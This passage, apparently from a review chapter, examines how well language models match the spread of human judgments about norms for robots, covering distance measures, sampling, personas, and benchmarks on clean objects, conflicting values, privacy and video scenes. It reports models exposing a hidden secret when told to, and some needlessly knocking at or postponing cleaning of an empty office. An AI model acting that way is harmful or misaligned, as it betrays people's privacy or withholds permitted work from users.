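When people are split evenly between low and high ratings that average 5, a model that predicts 5 makes no error by most of the measures used so far. But half of the people will object whatever the robot does. If 40 people all gave a 5, the average would be the same, and the designer's decision would hardly matter. A model that always answers 9 also hides the division, because half of the people reject that verdict. The designer therefore needs to know the share of people who gave each rating.

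### Measuring the distance between distributions

Let p<sub>k</sub> be the share of people who give the rating k, and q<sub>k</sub> the share of the model's answers that equal k. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>|

This is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's, so it runs from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the answers would have to move. On a scale with steps of one point, it is

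W = Σ |P<sub>k</sub> − Q<sub>k</sub>|

where P<sub>k</sub> and Q<sub>k</sub> are the shares of people's and the model's ratings at k or below. If the model always answers 9 about the hospital robot, half of its answers would have to move by 8 points, so TV is 0.5 and W is 0.5 × 8 = 4.

| Model's answers | Error of the average | TV | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Always 9 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
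| Half 2, half 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter 1, three quarters 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| All ten ratings equally often | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Each measure has a weakness. Total variation gives the worst possible score to the model that answers 2 and 8, although that model comes close to reproducing the division. The Wasserstein distance is 4 for any model that always gives the same rating, whatever that rating is. It also gives a fairly good score to the last model, which has no information about the act. Researchers should therefore compare every score with the score of an even spread.

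Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score, which for a single question is

S = 100 × (1 − TV of the model / TV of an even spread)

A perfect model scores 100 and an even spread of answers scores 0. For the hospital robot, always answering 5 scores −25 and always answering 9 scores 37.5. A model can therefore get a moderate score by siding with half the people.

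As with averages, the human data are a sample, so even a perfect model would not reach a distance of 0. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, calculated that 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution of their survey data would have an average total variation distance of 0.115 from it.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

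The most direct method is to ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. How much they vary depends on a setting called temperature. A model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the temperature T changes these probabilities before the program draws one:

p<sub>k</sub>(T) = p<sub>k</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

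If a model gives the rating 9 a probability of 90% and the rating 1 a probability of 10%, it answers 9 in 90% of runs at a temperature (T) of 1, in 99% at T = 0.5 and in 75% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the share of 9s approaches 100%. A designer can therefore produce almost any amount of disagreement between runs by adjusting the temperature, but raising it also makes the model more likely to give ratings that no person would give.

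As with lists of norms, repeated runs don't reproduce the variation between people, even at a normal temperature. *The Moral Turing Test* collected 30 answers per scenario from older GPT-3.5 models at a temperature of 0.7, chosen to imitate the variation among 30 people. Both people and models judged harmful acts differently when a scenario involved them personally, such as one about pushing someone off a bridge. The difference in averages, divided by the spread between respondents, was 0.69 for people and 12.1 for one of the models. Because average shares of "yes" answers can differ by at most 1, the spread between that model's runs must have been below about 0.08, much as if one respondent had answered 30 times.

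A second method is to read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, which avoids the noise of repeated sampling. However, these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models and are usually concentrated on one or two options. When Meister and colleagues told models how often a coin landed on heads and asked for a flip, the token probabilities did not match the stated chance. The models did much better when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

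The same study compared these methods on surveys of political opinions, attitudes in different countries, and interest in books. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats or women. The table shows the average TV. An even spread would score 0.363.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Anthropic's Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.226 |
| A sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 | 0.325 |
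| Token probabilities with adjusted temperature | 0.273 | 0.469 | not reported |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 | not reported |

GPT-4's token probabilities were much further from people's answers than an even spread across the options would be, while its stated percentages were closer. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that stated percentages matched people better than repeated sampling did for most general-purpose models. Repeated sampling tended to do better for models trained specifically on data about human behavior.

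Stated percentages can be too evenly spread, though. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared both methods with people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes in many countries. It measured spread by entropy, which appears to run here from 0, when all answers are the same, to 1, when all options are equally common. Entropy was 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. In one test, Mongolia was the second-closest of 66 countries and regions to the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so a guess of roughly equal percentages would match them well.

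Stated percentages may also be a poor guide to what the model does. When three models were asked to predict a group's opinion, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability for 37% of questions. A robot acts on a single answer, so it could tell the family every time even if its model's stated percentages show people evenly divided about telling them.

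Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models, this raised the share of questions on which the distribution's top answer matched the model's own from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the average TV between the distribution and people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. A designer who wants to learn about people should therefore use the stated percentages alone.

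### Overconfidence and plain error

A model makes a plain error when it gives the wrong answer to a question people agree on. It is overconfident when its answers are much more uniform than people's, even if its most common answer is the same as theirs. Detecting overconfidence requires data on how people's answers to the same questions are distributed, and some well-known studies don't have it.

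*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest large tests, gave 28 models 687 moral scenarios with a clear answer and 680 without one, all about what a person should do. Each scenario appeared in six forms, to average out effects of wording and order, and the models answered each form five or ten times at a temperature of 1. In the clear scenarios, most models picked the answer that human annotators preferred. In one of the exceptions, at least seven models strongly preferred the wrong answer, that a marathon runner should take a shortcut when no one would notice.

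In the ambiguous scenarios, most models gave mixed answers, but seven of them, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, had a clear preference in most cases. These seven typically split about 80 to 20 between the two options. When a terminally ill mother asked for help to end her life, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all strongly preferred to refuse. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that such views came from training on human preferences. But nobody had surveyed people on the ambiguous scenarios. A model that refuses in 80% of runs isn't overconfident if 80% of people would also refuse.

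*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares models with the distribution of human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human judgments, and ten models were asked the same number of times whether the behavior was acceptable. The paper reports the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers, which equals the TV when there are only two options. The GPT models came closest among single models, with an average difference of 0.25. Models agreed well with people when nearly everyone gave the same verdict. When people were almost evenly split, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave one verdict, usually "acceptable", in nearly every run.

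Chance explains only part of that gap. With 32 judgments on each side, even a perfect model would differ from people by about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma. Always predicting an even split would have been off by at most 0.10 on the most divided dilemmas (those where the majority was between 50% and 60%). Its average error across all dilemmas would have been about 0.25, because they were spread fairly evenly across levels of agreement. It would therefore have done about as well as the best single models on average and much better on contested cases, though it would be useless for clear ones.

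A panel that combined the models' answers did somewhat better, with a difference of 0.22 overall and about 0.30 on the most divided dilemmas. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Russo and colleagues improved agreement by prompting models with values sampled from people's explanations, which requires collecting those explanations first.

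*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of failure in a comparison of how people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In 14 scenarios about patients' age, drinking and number of dependents, the eight models were overconfident, with only 0.2% to 6.2% of their answers going against the most common choice, compared with 17.3% of people's answers. In a separate set of scenarios on which people were divided, most models often systematically chose the patient most people did not. Reproducing the spread of opinion would therefore not be enough, because the models also weighed the patients' characteristics differently.

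Training may be part of the reason models give one answer where people are divided. *SimBench* combines 20 sets of human data, from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and tests how well 45 models predict them. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than if they had spread their predictions evenly across the possible answers. Letting Claude reason first did not help. Hu and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions on questions where people agree and worsened them where people are divided. They attribute this to the training improving the model's grasp of the task but narrowing its range of answers.

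Ng and Kasneci's study is the only one of these in which the model plays a robot. They gave the models each choice about whom to help first 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. In about half of the 576 combinations of model, dilemma, prompt and country, the model made the same choice every time or almost every time. GPT-4o was often unanimous, but for the lower-status person in one dilemma and the higher-status person in another. When a CEO and a homeless patient both needed a rehabilitation session, it favored the homeless patient in all 100 runs in 9 of 16 cases. When a celebrity and an ordinary traveler both needed a ticket rebooked, it favored the celebrity in all 100 runs in 14 of 16 cases. People might make the same distinction, since health care and ticketing have different norms. However, the study has no human answers to these dilemmas, so it can show how rigid the models are, but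 not whether they are overconfident.

### Personas as a simulated population

A designer could also try to recreate the disagreement by describing a different person in each prompt, such as a 70-year-old retired nurse or a 25-year-old student, and collecting the answers. Researchers call such a simulated population a silicon sample. Scherrer and colleagues mention an early result in which GPT-3 reproduced the moral biases of political groups when the prompt gave it a political identity. This showed that a persona can move a model's answers in the expected direction, but reproducing how much people disagree is harder.

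Russo and colleagues gave each run a persona with either an age and gender drawn from the forum's users or scores for age, gender and politics inferred from the users' other activity. The results were slightly worse than those of the GPT models without personas. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tested whether personas based on groups that disagree more in real life also disagree more. On political opinions and on the self-driving-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine, the correlations were weak or negative for most models.

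Some of the weak effects may be realistic. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do themselves, and what would be appropriate, when a person's preference conflicts with a local norm, such as starting to eat before the host. The country where the scene took place predicted their answers best, while age and gender had small effects that were not statistically significant. A model whose answers barely change with the persona's age may therefore be right about age and still miss the disagreement among people of the same age.

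*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that, in a whistleblowing scenario, personas that differed in age, gender and student status produced only weak differences in moral judgments. The researchers had no such details about the individual human participants, so they could not check whether differences among real people were larger.

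It also matters which characteristics the personas specify. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a persona's ideology and personality changed models' moral judgments more than its age or country did. People might be divided over the hospital robot by how much they value privacy or whether they have cared for a sick relative. Personas that specify only age and gender would leave out both.

Borah and colleagues also tested whether models' answers varied more on the situations that divided people. Even with persona prompts, the highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Some models were good at matching the answer most people chose but not the share of people who chose it. Personas reduced the average error in that share for two small models (from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen) but increased it for DeepSeek (from 0.092 to 0.128). Most of the models in the main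 comparison were small, so stronger ones might do better.

People agreed least about scenes set in their own country, perhaps because they know how flexible its norms are. This complicates designers' work, because a hospital's patients may disagree about an act that outsiders consider clearly right or wrong.

Before treating differences between personas as disagreement, a designer should run each persona prompt several times and compare how much the answers vary within a persona and between personas. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) made this comparison with a moral questionnaire and 15 models. The models differed by more than a factor of ten in how consistently they answered as the same persona, and the Claude models were the most consistent. They differed only slightly in how much their answers changed from one persona to another.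 In a model with low consistency, much of the apparent disagreement between personas is random variation.

### Asking instead of deciding

When opinion is divided, a robot could ask the patient or leave the decision to a nurse. Without a fixed rule, its model would have to recognize contested cases and choose to defer. Dickerson and colleagues tested something similar by adding the option "flip a coin" to the kidney scenarios. People used it across nearly all scenarios, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made a difference for some models, but they still rarely chose these options.

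Training models on human decisions made them choose to flip a coin more often, but often not in the cases where people did. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin flip. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of those choices were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin flip. The best model predicted 65.8% of decisions correctly, about as many as a simple decision tree trained on the same data (64.4%).

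A designer would therefore do better to base the decision to ask on people's ratings than on the model's uncertainty. The robot could, for example, ask whenever at least a quarter of the people surveyed rate an act on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the majority. With 40 raters, a share of 25% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so acts near the threshold need more raters or a lower threshold. Reporting skipped medication is far above the threshold, at 50%. Asking each time could annoy patients, and could come too late if the patient is already confused or unwell, so the hospital could instead ask patients on admission whom the robot may tell and about what.

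## Tasks in which the model must apply a norm

In most studies that compare models with people, the researcher names an act and the model rates it. But a robot often has to apply norms that nobody mentions. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen says to a robot, "Pass me a mug." One mug within reach is clean and two have old coffee in them. The person almost certainly wants the clean one, because people serve drinks in clean mugs. If the person is washing up after a party, the same request is probably for a dirty one.

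A model that answers yes to "Should you serve coffee in a clean mug?" has stated the norm. To act on the norm, it must recall it unprompted, notice what the speaker is doing and which mugs are dirty, and choose accordingly. It could fail at any of these steps and still answer a questionnaire perfectly. It could also choose the right mug without knowing the norm, for instance by always preferring whatever the text describes as clean, but it would then choose the wrong mug when the task is washing up.

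### Which object does the speaker mean?

The mug example comes from *Where Norms and References Collide*, whose test set is called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). The researchers wrote 120 short scenes, each with a robot, a task such as cooking or tidying, five to seven objects, and an ambiguous request. In one, a person cooking says "hand me the spatula", and the robot can see one clean spatula and two dirty ones. The scenes fall into nine groups. Each of seven groups involves one norm, such as serving with clean items, not cleaning things that someone is using, or dealing with hazards like a broken plate first. In the other two, norms conflict. For example, a tidying robot should deal with a hazard before a dirty item, and in a library it should remove dirty items from the floor before it tidies the books.

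The researchers then recruited 210 people online. Each read six scenes, marked the object or objects they thought the speaker meant, and gave a reason. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they had expected got the most votes or tied for the most. A program generated 9,000 scenes from these, 1,000 for each group, by swapping in other objects and settings while keeping properties such as "clean" and "dirty". The request in 4,000 of them is "pick it up", which doesn't name a kind of object.

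People read about a robot, but the generated scenes seem to replace it with a human. In the paper's example, a human called Jordan asks another human, Taylor, for a mug. The change hardly matters for clean mugs, but it might for broken glass, which people may prefer a robot to pick up.

Twelve models took the test in three versions. In the second version, they received both a description of the scene and a formal code that lists each object and its properties. The third version also included a list of all the norms.

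| Model | Description only | With code | With code and list of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 45% | 44% | 71% |

Picking an object at random would be right about one time in six. The researchers conclude that current models have little inherent knowledge of such norms but can follow them when someone states them. They suggest that reporting bias in the training text is one cause of this lack of knowledge.

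### Do the models lack the norms?

This conclusion treats the expected object as the correct answer, but people were far from unanimous about it. Of the 460 responses to the 51 scenes, half named only the expected object, 34% named it along with others, and 16% left it out. Across the nine groups, the share who chose only the expected object ranged from 31% to 65%. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa for many raters, was between −0.11 and 0.22, though kappa can be low even when most answers match. The researchers had already dropped the other 69 scenes, in which some other object got more votes, so they had misjudged people's most common answer more often than not.

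An individual person would score an estimated 50% to 84% on the same test. The lower figure assumes that everyone who marked several objects would have settled on a wrong one, and the higher figure assumes that they would all have settled on the expected one. Eleven of the models also answered the 51 original scenes, without code or a list of norms, and scored between 39% and 69%, with an average of 53%. With so few scenes, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. On average, the models were therefore anywhere from about as accurate as an individual person to about 30 points worse. That range is too wide to support a claim that they lack the norms. The paper gives no score for GPT-4.1 on these scenes.

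The jump to 99.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the listed norms are the rules that generated the answers. One norm, for example, is to use clean kitchen items in a serving task. The scene states the task and which items are clean, so the model only has to look up the rule. GPT-4.1's score shows that it can apply rules it is given, but not how it would have answered if asked whether people serve drinks in clean mugs. It would probably have said yes, so the list may mostly have told the model which of several sensible norms the researchers had in mind.

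Two more conditions could separate these explanations. In the first, a model would write down the norms it considers relevant before choosing an object. If its score then rose to nearly 100%, it already had the norms but failed to retrieve them without being prompted. In the second, some human participants would also receive the list. If their agreement with the expected answers rose as steeply as the models' scores, people too would be learning from the list which answers the researchers intended.

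Low scores are harder to explain when the model has been given the norms. Even with the full list, nine of the ten open models scored between 54% and 80%, and Llama-3 3B scored only 27%, so they often chose the wrong object. Llama-3 3B also lost more than 20 points when it received the code in addition to the description, so the format probably caused some of its errors. Small models like this matter because a robot may need to run its model on board. The researchers ran the open models in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy.

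All twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers caution against generalizing the results to every state-of-the-art model. Nobody appears to have published SNIC scores for 2026 models.

### Learning a norm from people's reactions

A designer who can't list a community's norms might hope the robot will learn them from people's reactions. Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, using a debate among programs about exam questions. The established members follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message or writing more than 400 words. They share their reasoning with a newcomer only if its message also follows the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer benefits from learning the norm because the others' reasoning improves its answers.

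Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a frontier model. They did better with an added component that studied the members' messages and edited the newcomer's messages to match, but they also copied habits of individual members that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave some members lengthy habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying left less room for the answer. Children in similar experiments copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. Most of the models kept copying, and their answers and their compliance with the real norm got much worse.

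The norms were arbitrary rules about text, and the study involved no robots or human raters, so the result applies to robots only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a library robot that learns by watching might pick up one librarian's habit of humming as well as the rule about whispering.

### Spotting a broken rule

In an earlier experiment, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can detect violations of norms it is given. They wrote ten norms for a household with two parents and two young children. A program generated 80 stories with only human characters, each made up of 6 to 30 events, such as Emily entering the study or the phone ringing. The prompt contained the norms and a story, and the model had to decide for each norm whether anyone had violated it. Three people from a group of nine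 computer science students and recent graduates judged each story, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

GPT-4 matched the majority in 86% of cases, compared with 81% for Mixtral and 58% for Llama 2, both open models. Its accuracy depended heavily on the norm. It was 100% on whether someone had entered an occupied bathroom, but only 62.5% on whether fruit and vegetables other than bananas were in the refrigerator.

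GPT-4 had a more serious weakness than its average accuracy suggests, because it missed 51% of the violations that people saw. It raised a false alarm in 4% of the cases where people saw none. Together with the overall accuracy, these rates imply that people saw a violation in about a fifth of the 800 judgments. A program that always answered "no violation" would then have been right about 80% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4. By the same calculation, GPT-4's kappa was about 0.5.

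He et al. found that GPT-4 did better on norms for particular roles (94%), such as keeping children out of crawl spaces, than on norms for everyone (81%). The roles may have little to do with this gap, because the norms also differ in how hard they are to check. To check the crawl-space norm, a model only has to match a child's name to a room. The norm that whoever is nearest to a ringing phone must answer it applies to everyone, and to check it a model has to keep track of where each person is. GPT-4 got this norm right 70% of the time. The two groups of norms are also small, with only four and six items.

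GPT-4 also did better on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (82.5%). He and colleagues suspect the reason is that training text contains more prohibitions. Another possible reason is that breaking a prohibition is an event in the story, while breaking an obligation often means something did not happen. A robot watching for breaches of library rules might likewise notice a phone call more readily than an unreturned book.

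These models are now several generations old, and the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

### When norms conflict

Malle and colleagues propose that a robot facing conflicting norms should compare their strengths. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) studied how models choose when several norms are relevant at once. Their dataset contains 8,707 household scenes, each with an image from the robot's point of view, a description of the robot's task, and about seven possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in the hallway and a woman sits crying against the wall. The robot could clean the floor, which puts safety first, or comfort her. Each action is labeled with the norm it puts first, from a list of ten that includes safety, privacy, efficiency, honesty and accommodation (adapting to what people are doing).

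Ten vision-language models each chose the most appropriate action in every scene five times. Han and colleagues summarized the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each norm i a positive weight w<sub>i</sub> such that

P(i preferred to j) = w<sub>i</sub> / (w<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>)

Each choice counts as a win for the chosen action's norm over the norms of the actions not chosen. If safety had a weight of 2 and privacy a weight of 0.5, for example, a model would choose a safety action over a privacy action in 80% of the comparisons between them. About 27% of the actions are labeled safety and 8% privacy, but this doesn't bias the weights, because if a model chose at random, the two norms in any pair would on average beat each other equally often.

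Safety and accommodation had consistently high weights. Privacy and security, which here means safeguarding sensitive information, had low weights in several models.

Han and colleagues then told each model which norm to put first. When this was the norm behind the model's own default choice, the model picked a matching action 65% to 80% of the time. When it was a different norm, the rate was only 13.4% to 24.6%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The instruction still influenced the models' choices, because without it they would seldom have picked an action that matched that norm.

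Recognizing which norm an action served helped the models only a little. Han and colleagues tested this separately and found that even when a model had identified the norm correctly, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. This resembles the gap that Reblitz-Richardson found between what a model judges right and what it does in a role, though here the model is supposed to follow someone else's priorities.

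The labels come largely from models, which makes these numbers harder to interpret. Five language models wrote the scenes, the actions and the imagined reactions of the people affected. A model then extracted the value each action served from those reactions, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted the values into the ten norms. Two of the researchers checked samples of about 100 each of the scenes, actions, values and images, and mostly agreed with the automatic quality checks. They don't report a similar check of the final sorting. Training one small model on the dataset raised its success with conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%, but raised its score on a related test with labels based on human data only from 48% to 53.5%. Much of what it learned may therefore be how the labeling models apply the labels.

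All ten models are also small models used in robotics research. Han and colleagues deliberately left out general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 have the same preferences.

### What people want from a household robot

No one has asked people to choose among the actions in RobotValues, but the ten norms come from a survey by Li and colleagues, who presented 15 situations to 301 respondents in the United States and 435 in China. Each situation offered two or three actions that each represented one norm, and people rated every action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of the situations.

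| Situation | What the robot could do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Enter at once (safety) | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first (privacy) | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Ordering groceries without payment details | Ask the owner (security) | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases (efficiency) | 3.72 | 4.47 |
| Someone walks toward the robot on its side of the hallway | Keep to the right (compliance with social rules) | 2.65 | 3.34 |
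| | Move aside (accommodation) | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| Someone asks for an opinion on an outfit | Judge honestly (honesty) | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Judge tactfully (consideration) | 3.94 | 5.14 |

Some of the models' preferences look reasonable compared with these ratings. People in both countries wanted the robot to accommodate a person in the hallway. In the bathroom, Americans wanted it to put safety before privacy, while Chinese respondents slightly preferred that it knock. A model that favors safety over privacy would therefore match the American average but not the Chinese one.

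In the grocery scenario, by contrast, respondents in both countries wanted the robot to ask before it used stored payment information, by a wide margin in the United States and a smaller one in China. If the models' low weight for security carried over to this situation, they would choose the action people like less. But that weight is estimated from the least data, since only 1.4% of the actions in RobotValues have the security label. Han and colleagues also cite surveys in which privacy concerns affected people's willingness to use a household robot.

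People's priorities also depended on the stakes. They were more willing to let the robot barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe, and less willing to let it hold its course in the hallway when the person was elderly or disabled. A single weight per norm averages over such differences. Two models with the same weight for safety could behave very differently if one of them barged in for even minor leaks.

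The survey's Chinese respondents were about ten years younger on average, so age may explain some of the differences between countries. An action can also serve norms besides the one it is meant to represent. When a dinner guest may be allergic to a dish, people in both countries most liked the robot quietly telling the owner. Li and colleagues count this as consideration for feelings, but it also protects the guest. The countries differed on the other two actions, with Americans rating doing nothing 1.66 and Chinese respondents rating it 4.21. Li and colleagues suggest that people in China take food allergies less seriously. If so, the two groups may have agreed on the norms and differed about the danger.

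### Privacy against an instruction

Studies of privacy support the suspicion that models give it too little weight, at least when they have been asked to do something else. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) tested 16 models on more than 400 scenes in homes, offices and public places, written as structured text. In some scenes, the robot has a task but also sees a sign that something should stay private. For example, it sees someone hiding a gift and then has to clear the desk. Depending on the model, up to 86% of answers put the task before privacy.

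*How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* repeated the idea in 2026 with newer models and simulated scenes. The model sees someone hide an item and hears why, for instance that a parent doesn't want the children to see her pill bottles. Someone who doesn't know this then tells the robot to take everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model must pick all the suitable actions from three options, two harmless and one involving the hidden item. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked exactly the two harmless actions 51% of the time, and most of the other models did so less than 30% of the time. Random selection would do so 14% of the time.

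Gemini 3 Flash and a ByteDance model selected all three actions more than half the time, which carried out the request and exposed the secret. For the models that could process sound, replacing the recorded dialogue with a transcript hardly changed the results, so errors in processing the audio were not the cause. Letting the models reason first made two of them more likely to obey the request. The researchers suggest that reasoning keeps the models focused on the explicit command at the expense of the limit they had to infer.

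The researchers wrote these scenes to make the wish for privacy unambiguous, and the answers follow from that design, not from a survey. That seems safe for hidden pill bottles. Both studies also include scenes with human ratings, in which the model must choose the most appropriate action as the setting changes. The best scores were 59% in the 2025 study and 65% in the 2026 one. These shared ratings come from only five PhD-level raters, so they are weak evidence of what residents or office workers would want. Some errors in the 2026 study were mild, because the more accurate models often chose another action that the raters had liked.

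### Which norms fail

The human responses to SNIC, sorted by the kind of norm, show where even the reference standard is weak:

| Kind of norm | Scenes | Only the expected object | The expected object and others | Other objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use clean things, and clean dirty ones | 32 | 56% | 32% | 13% |
| Leave decorative things and things in use alone | 4 | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| Deal with hazards first | 7 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
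| Two norms conflict | 8 | 33% | 42% | 25% |

**Unstated physical norms.** The best human data are on cleanliness, where models chose the expected object only about half the time when the norm was not stated. Newer models also miss norms that depend on what a person is doing. In the 2026 privacy study, nine of ten models had a robot speak to a resident while delivering water, whether the resident was waiting for it or on a phone call. Several stronger models were too cautious in another scenario, and had the robot knock or postpone cleaning when an office was empty.

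**Ownership norms** are the least tested kind. SNIC's scenes state whether an object is communal or belongs to someone, and the paper mentions a norm against touching other people's things, but none of the nine groups tests it. Only two of the scenes about things in use were kept. SNIC offers no score for questions of this kind, such as whether a library robot may clear away a reader's open book.

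**Hazards.** In RobotValues, models favor safety when an action is labeled as the safe one. Recognizing that "pick it up" refers to the broken plate is a different task, and people disagreed about it too. In SNIC, the models that were better at choosing clean cooking tools tended to do worse when they had to put a hazard before a dirty item. The researchers interpret this as the models ranking tidiness above safety, but the same pattern could arise if some models favor objects described as clean.

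**Conflicts.** People agreed least on these scenes, especially the library ones, where only 31% chose just the expected object. A model's failure on these scenes is therefore weak evidence against it. Failure to follow an explicit priority, as in RobotValues, is stronger evidence, because the person giving the instruction has already settled the conflict.

**Privacy.** Both old and new models make privacy errors, in text and in simulated scenes, mostly by carrying out requests that should have been limited. But telling a model to always put privacy first would be a poor remedy. Shen and colleagues also wrote emergencies in which a robot hears a cry for help from a neighboring apartment. More than 15% of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly respected the neighbors' privacy instead of getting help.

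## From written descriptions to robot behavior that is seen

Most of the tests described so far give the model a written account of a situation. One item in the communication survey that Wachowiak and colleagues put to GPT-4 describes a robot that drives between two people who are talking, so that they have to step back. Whoever wrote this description had already picked out the two people in the video, noticed that they were talking, and worked out that they moved because of the robot, which leaves a reader little to do except disapprove of the robot's behavior. A real robot has to reach the same conclusions by itself from camera images, sound and distance readings.

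Descriptions also omit details. "The robot returns a book to the shelf" does not specify how fast the robot drives, how close it passes to readers, how loud its motors are, or whether it waits for a visitor to move away from the shelf. Visitors might welcome the act done one way and resent it done another. A model's judgments may therefore match people's judgments of the sentence but not of the behavior they see, either because the model misinterprets the scene or because people react to something the sentence omits.

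### How much people rely on what they see

Distance alone can change how appropriate people find a robot's action. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020) presents the living-room ratings that Zhang and Soh later used to test language models. People found vacuuming and carrying large objects inappropriate when the robot was very close to them, but they rated starting a conversation higher when the robot was closer. Whether the robot faced the group also greatly affected the ratings for starting a conversation. Someone who reads only that "a robot starts a conversation" has to imagine the robot's distance and direction, and different readers may imagine them differently.

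Two recent benchmarks varied how much of a scene people could see when judging a robot's actions. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) asked five people to judge 200 possible robot actions with and without a picture of the scene. Their scores dropped substantially without the picture. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments from a short video, a single frame of that video, and a written description of the action. People did better with the frame than with the description alone, and better still with the video.

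These results are weaker evidence about vignettes than they seem, because the words-only condition named the action without describing the scene. The researchers also chose items where the scene matters. Fang and colleagues removed any action that people could judge without the picture, and Che and colleagues removed actions that were trivial to judge. The scores measure how well people match the majority verdict, so they don't show whether people become stricter or more lenient when they see more.

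Neither comparison put participants in a room with a robot, where they might react differently again. They would have to step aside for the robot themselves instead of watching others do it on video. Their judgments could be harsher or milder in person, since a robot that looks alarming on a screen may turn out to be small and slow. Wang and colleagues' review of robots that run on language models includes avatars in virtual or augmented reality alongside physical robots, because both allow spatial and interactive presence. That is a reasonable way to define a field, but it doesn't show that people judge a breach of manners the same way in both.

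A gap between a text study and a live study could also come from many things besides the medium, such as the robot or the wording of the questions. To isolate the effect of the medium, a study could randomly assign people to read about, watch, meet in virtual reality, or meet in person the same robot doing the same thing. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a half-point difference with 80% power takes about 250 people per medium, and detecting a full-point difference takes about 63. Researchers could easily recruit 250 people online, but would struggle to arrange for that many to meet a physical robot.

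### GPT-4 and the original videos

Wachowiak and colleagues also gave the 16 videos from the communication survey to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They took one frame every three seconds, about eight per video, and added a transcript of all speech. They checked that the situation was still understandable from the frames.

When asked to describe each video, the model got half of them right. It did well on several videos that depended on dialogue, and it identified an out-of-order sign and a user smiling at a joke. But it mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp, and when the robot moved inefficiently, the model mentioned only that the robot eventually succeeded. It also missed that people had to get out of the robot's way, which was the point of the video described above.

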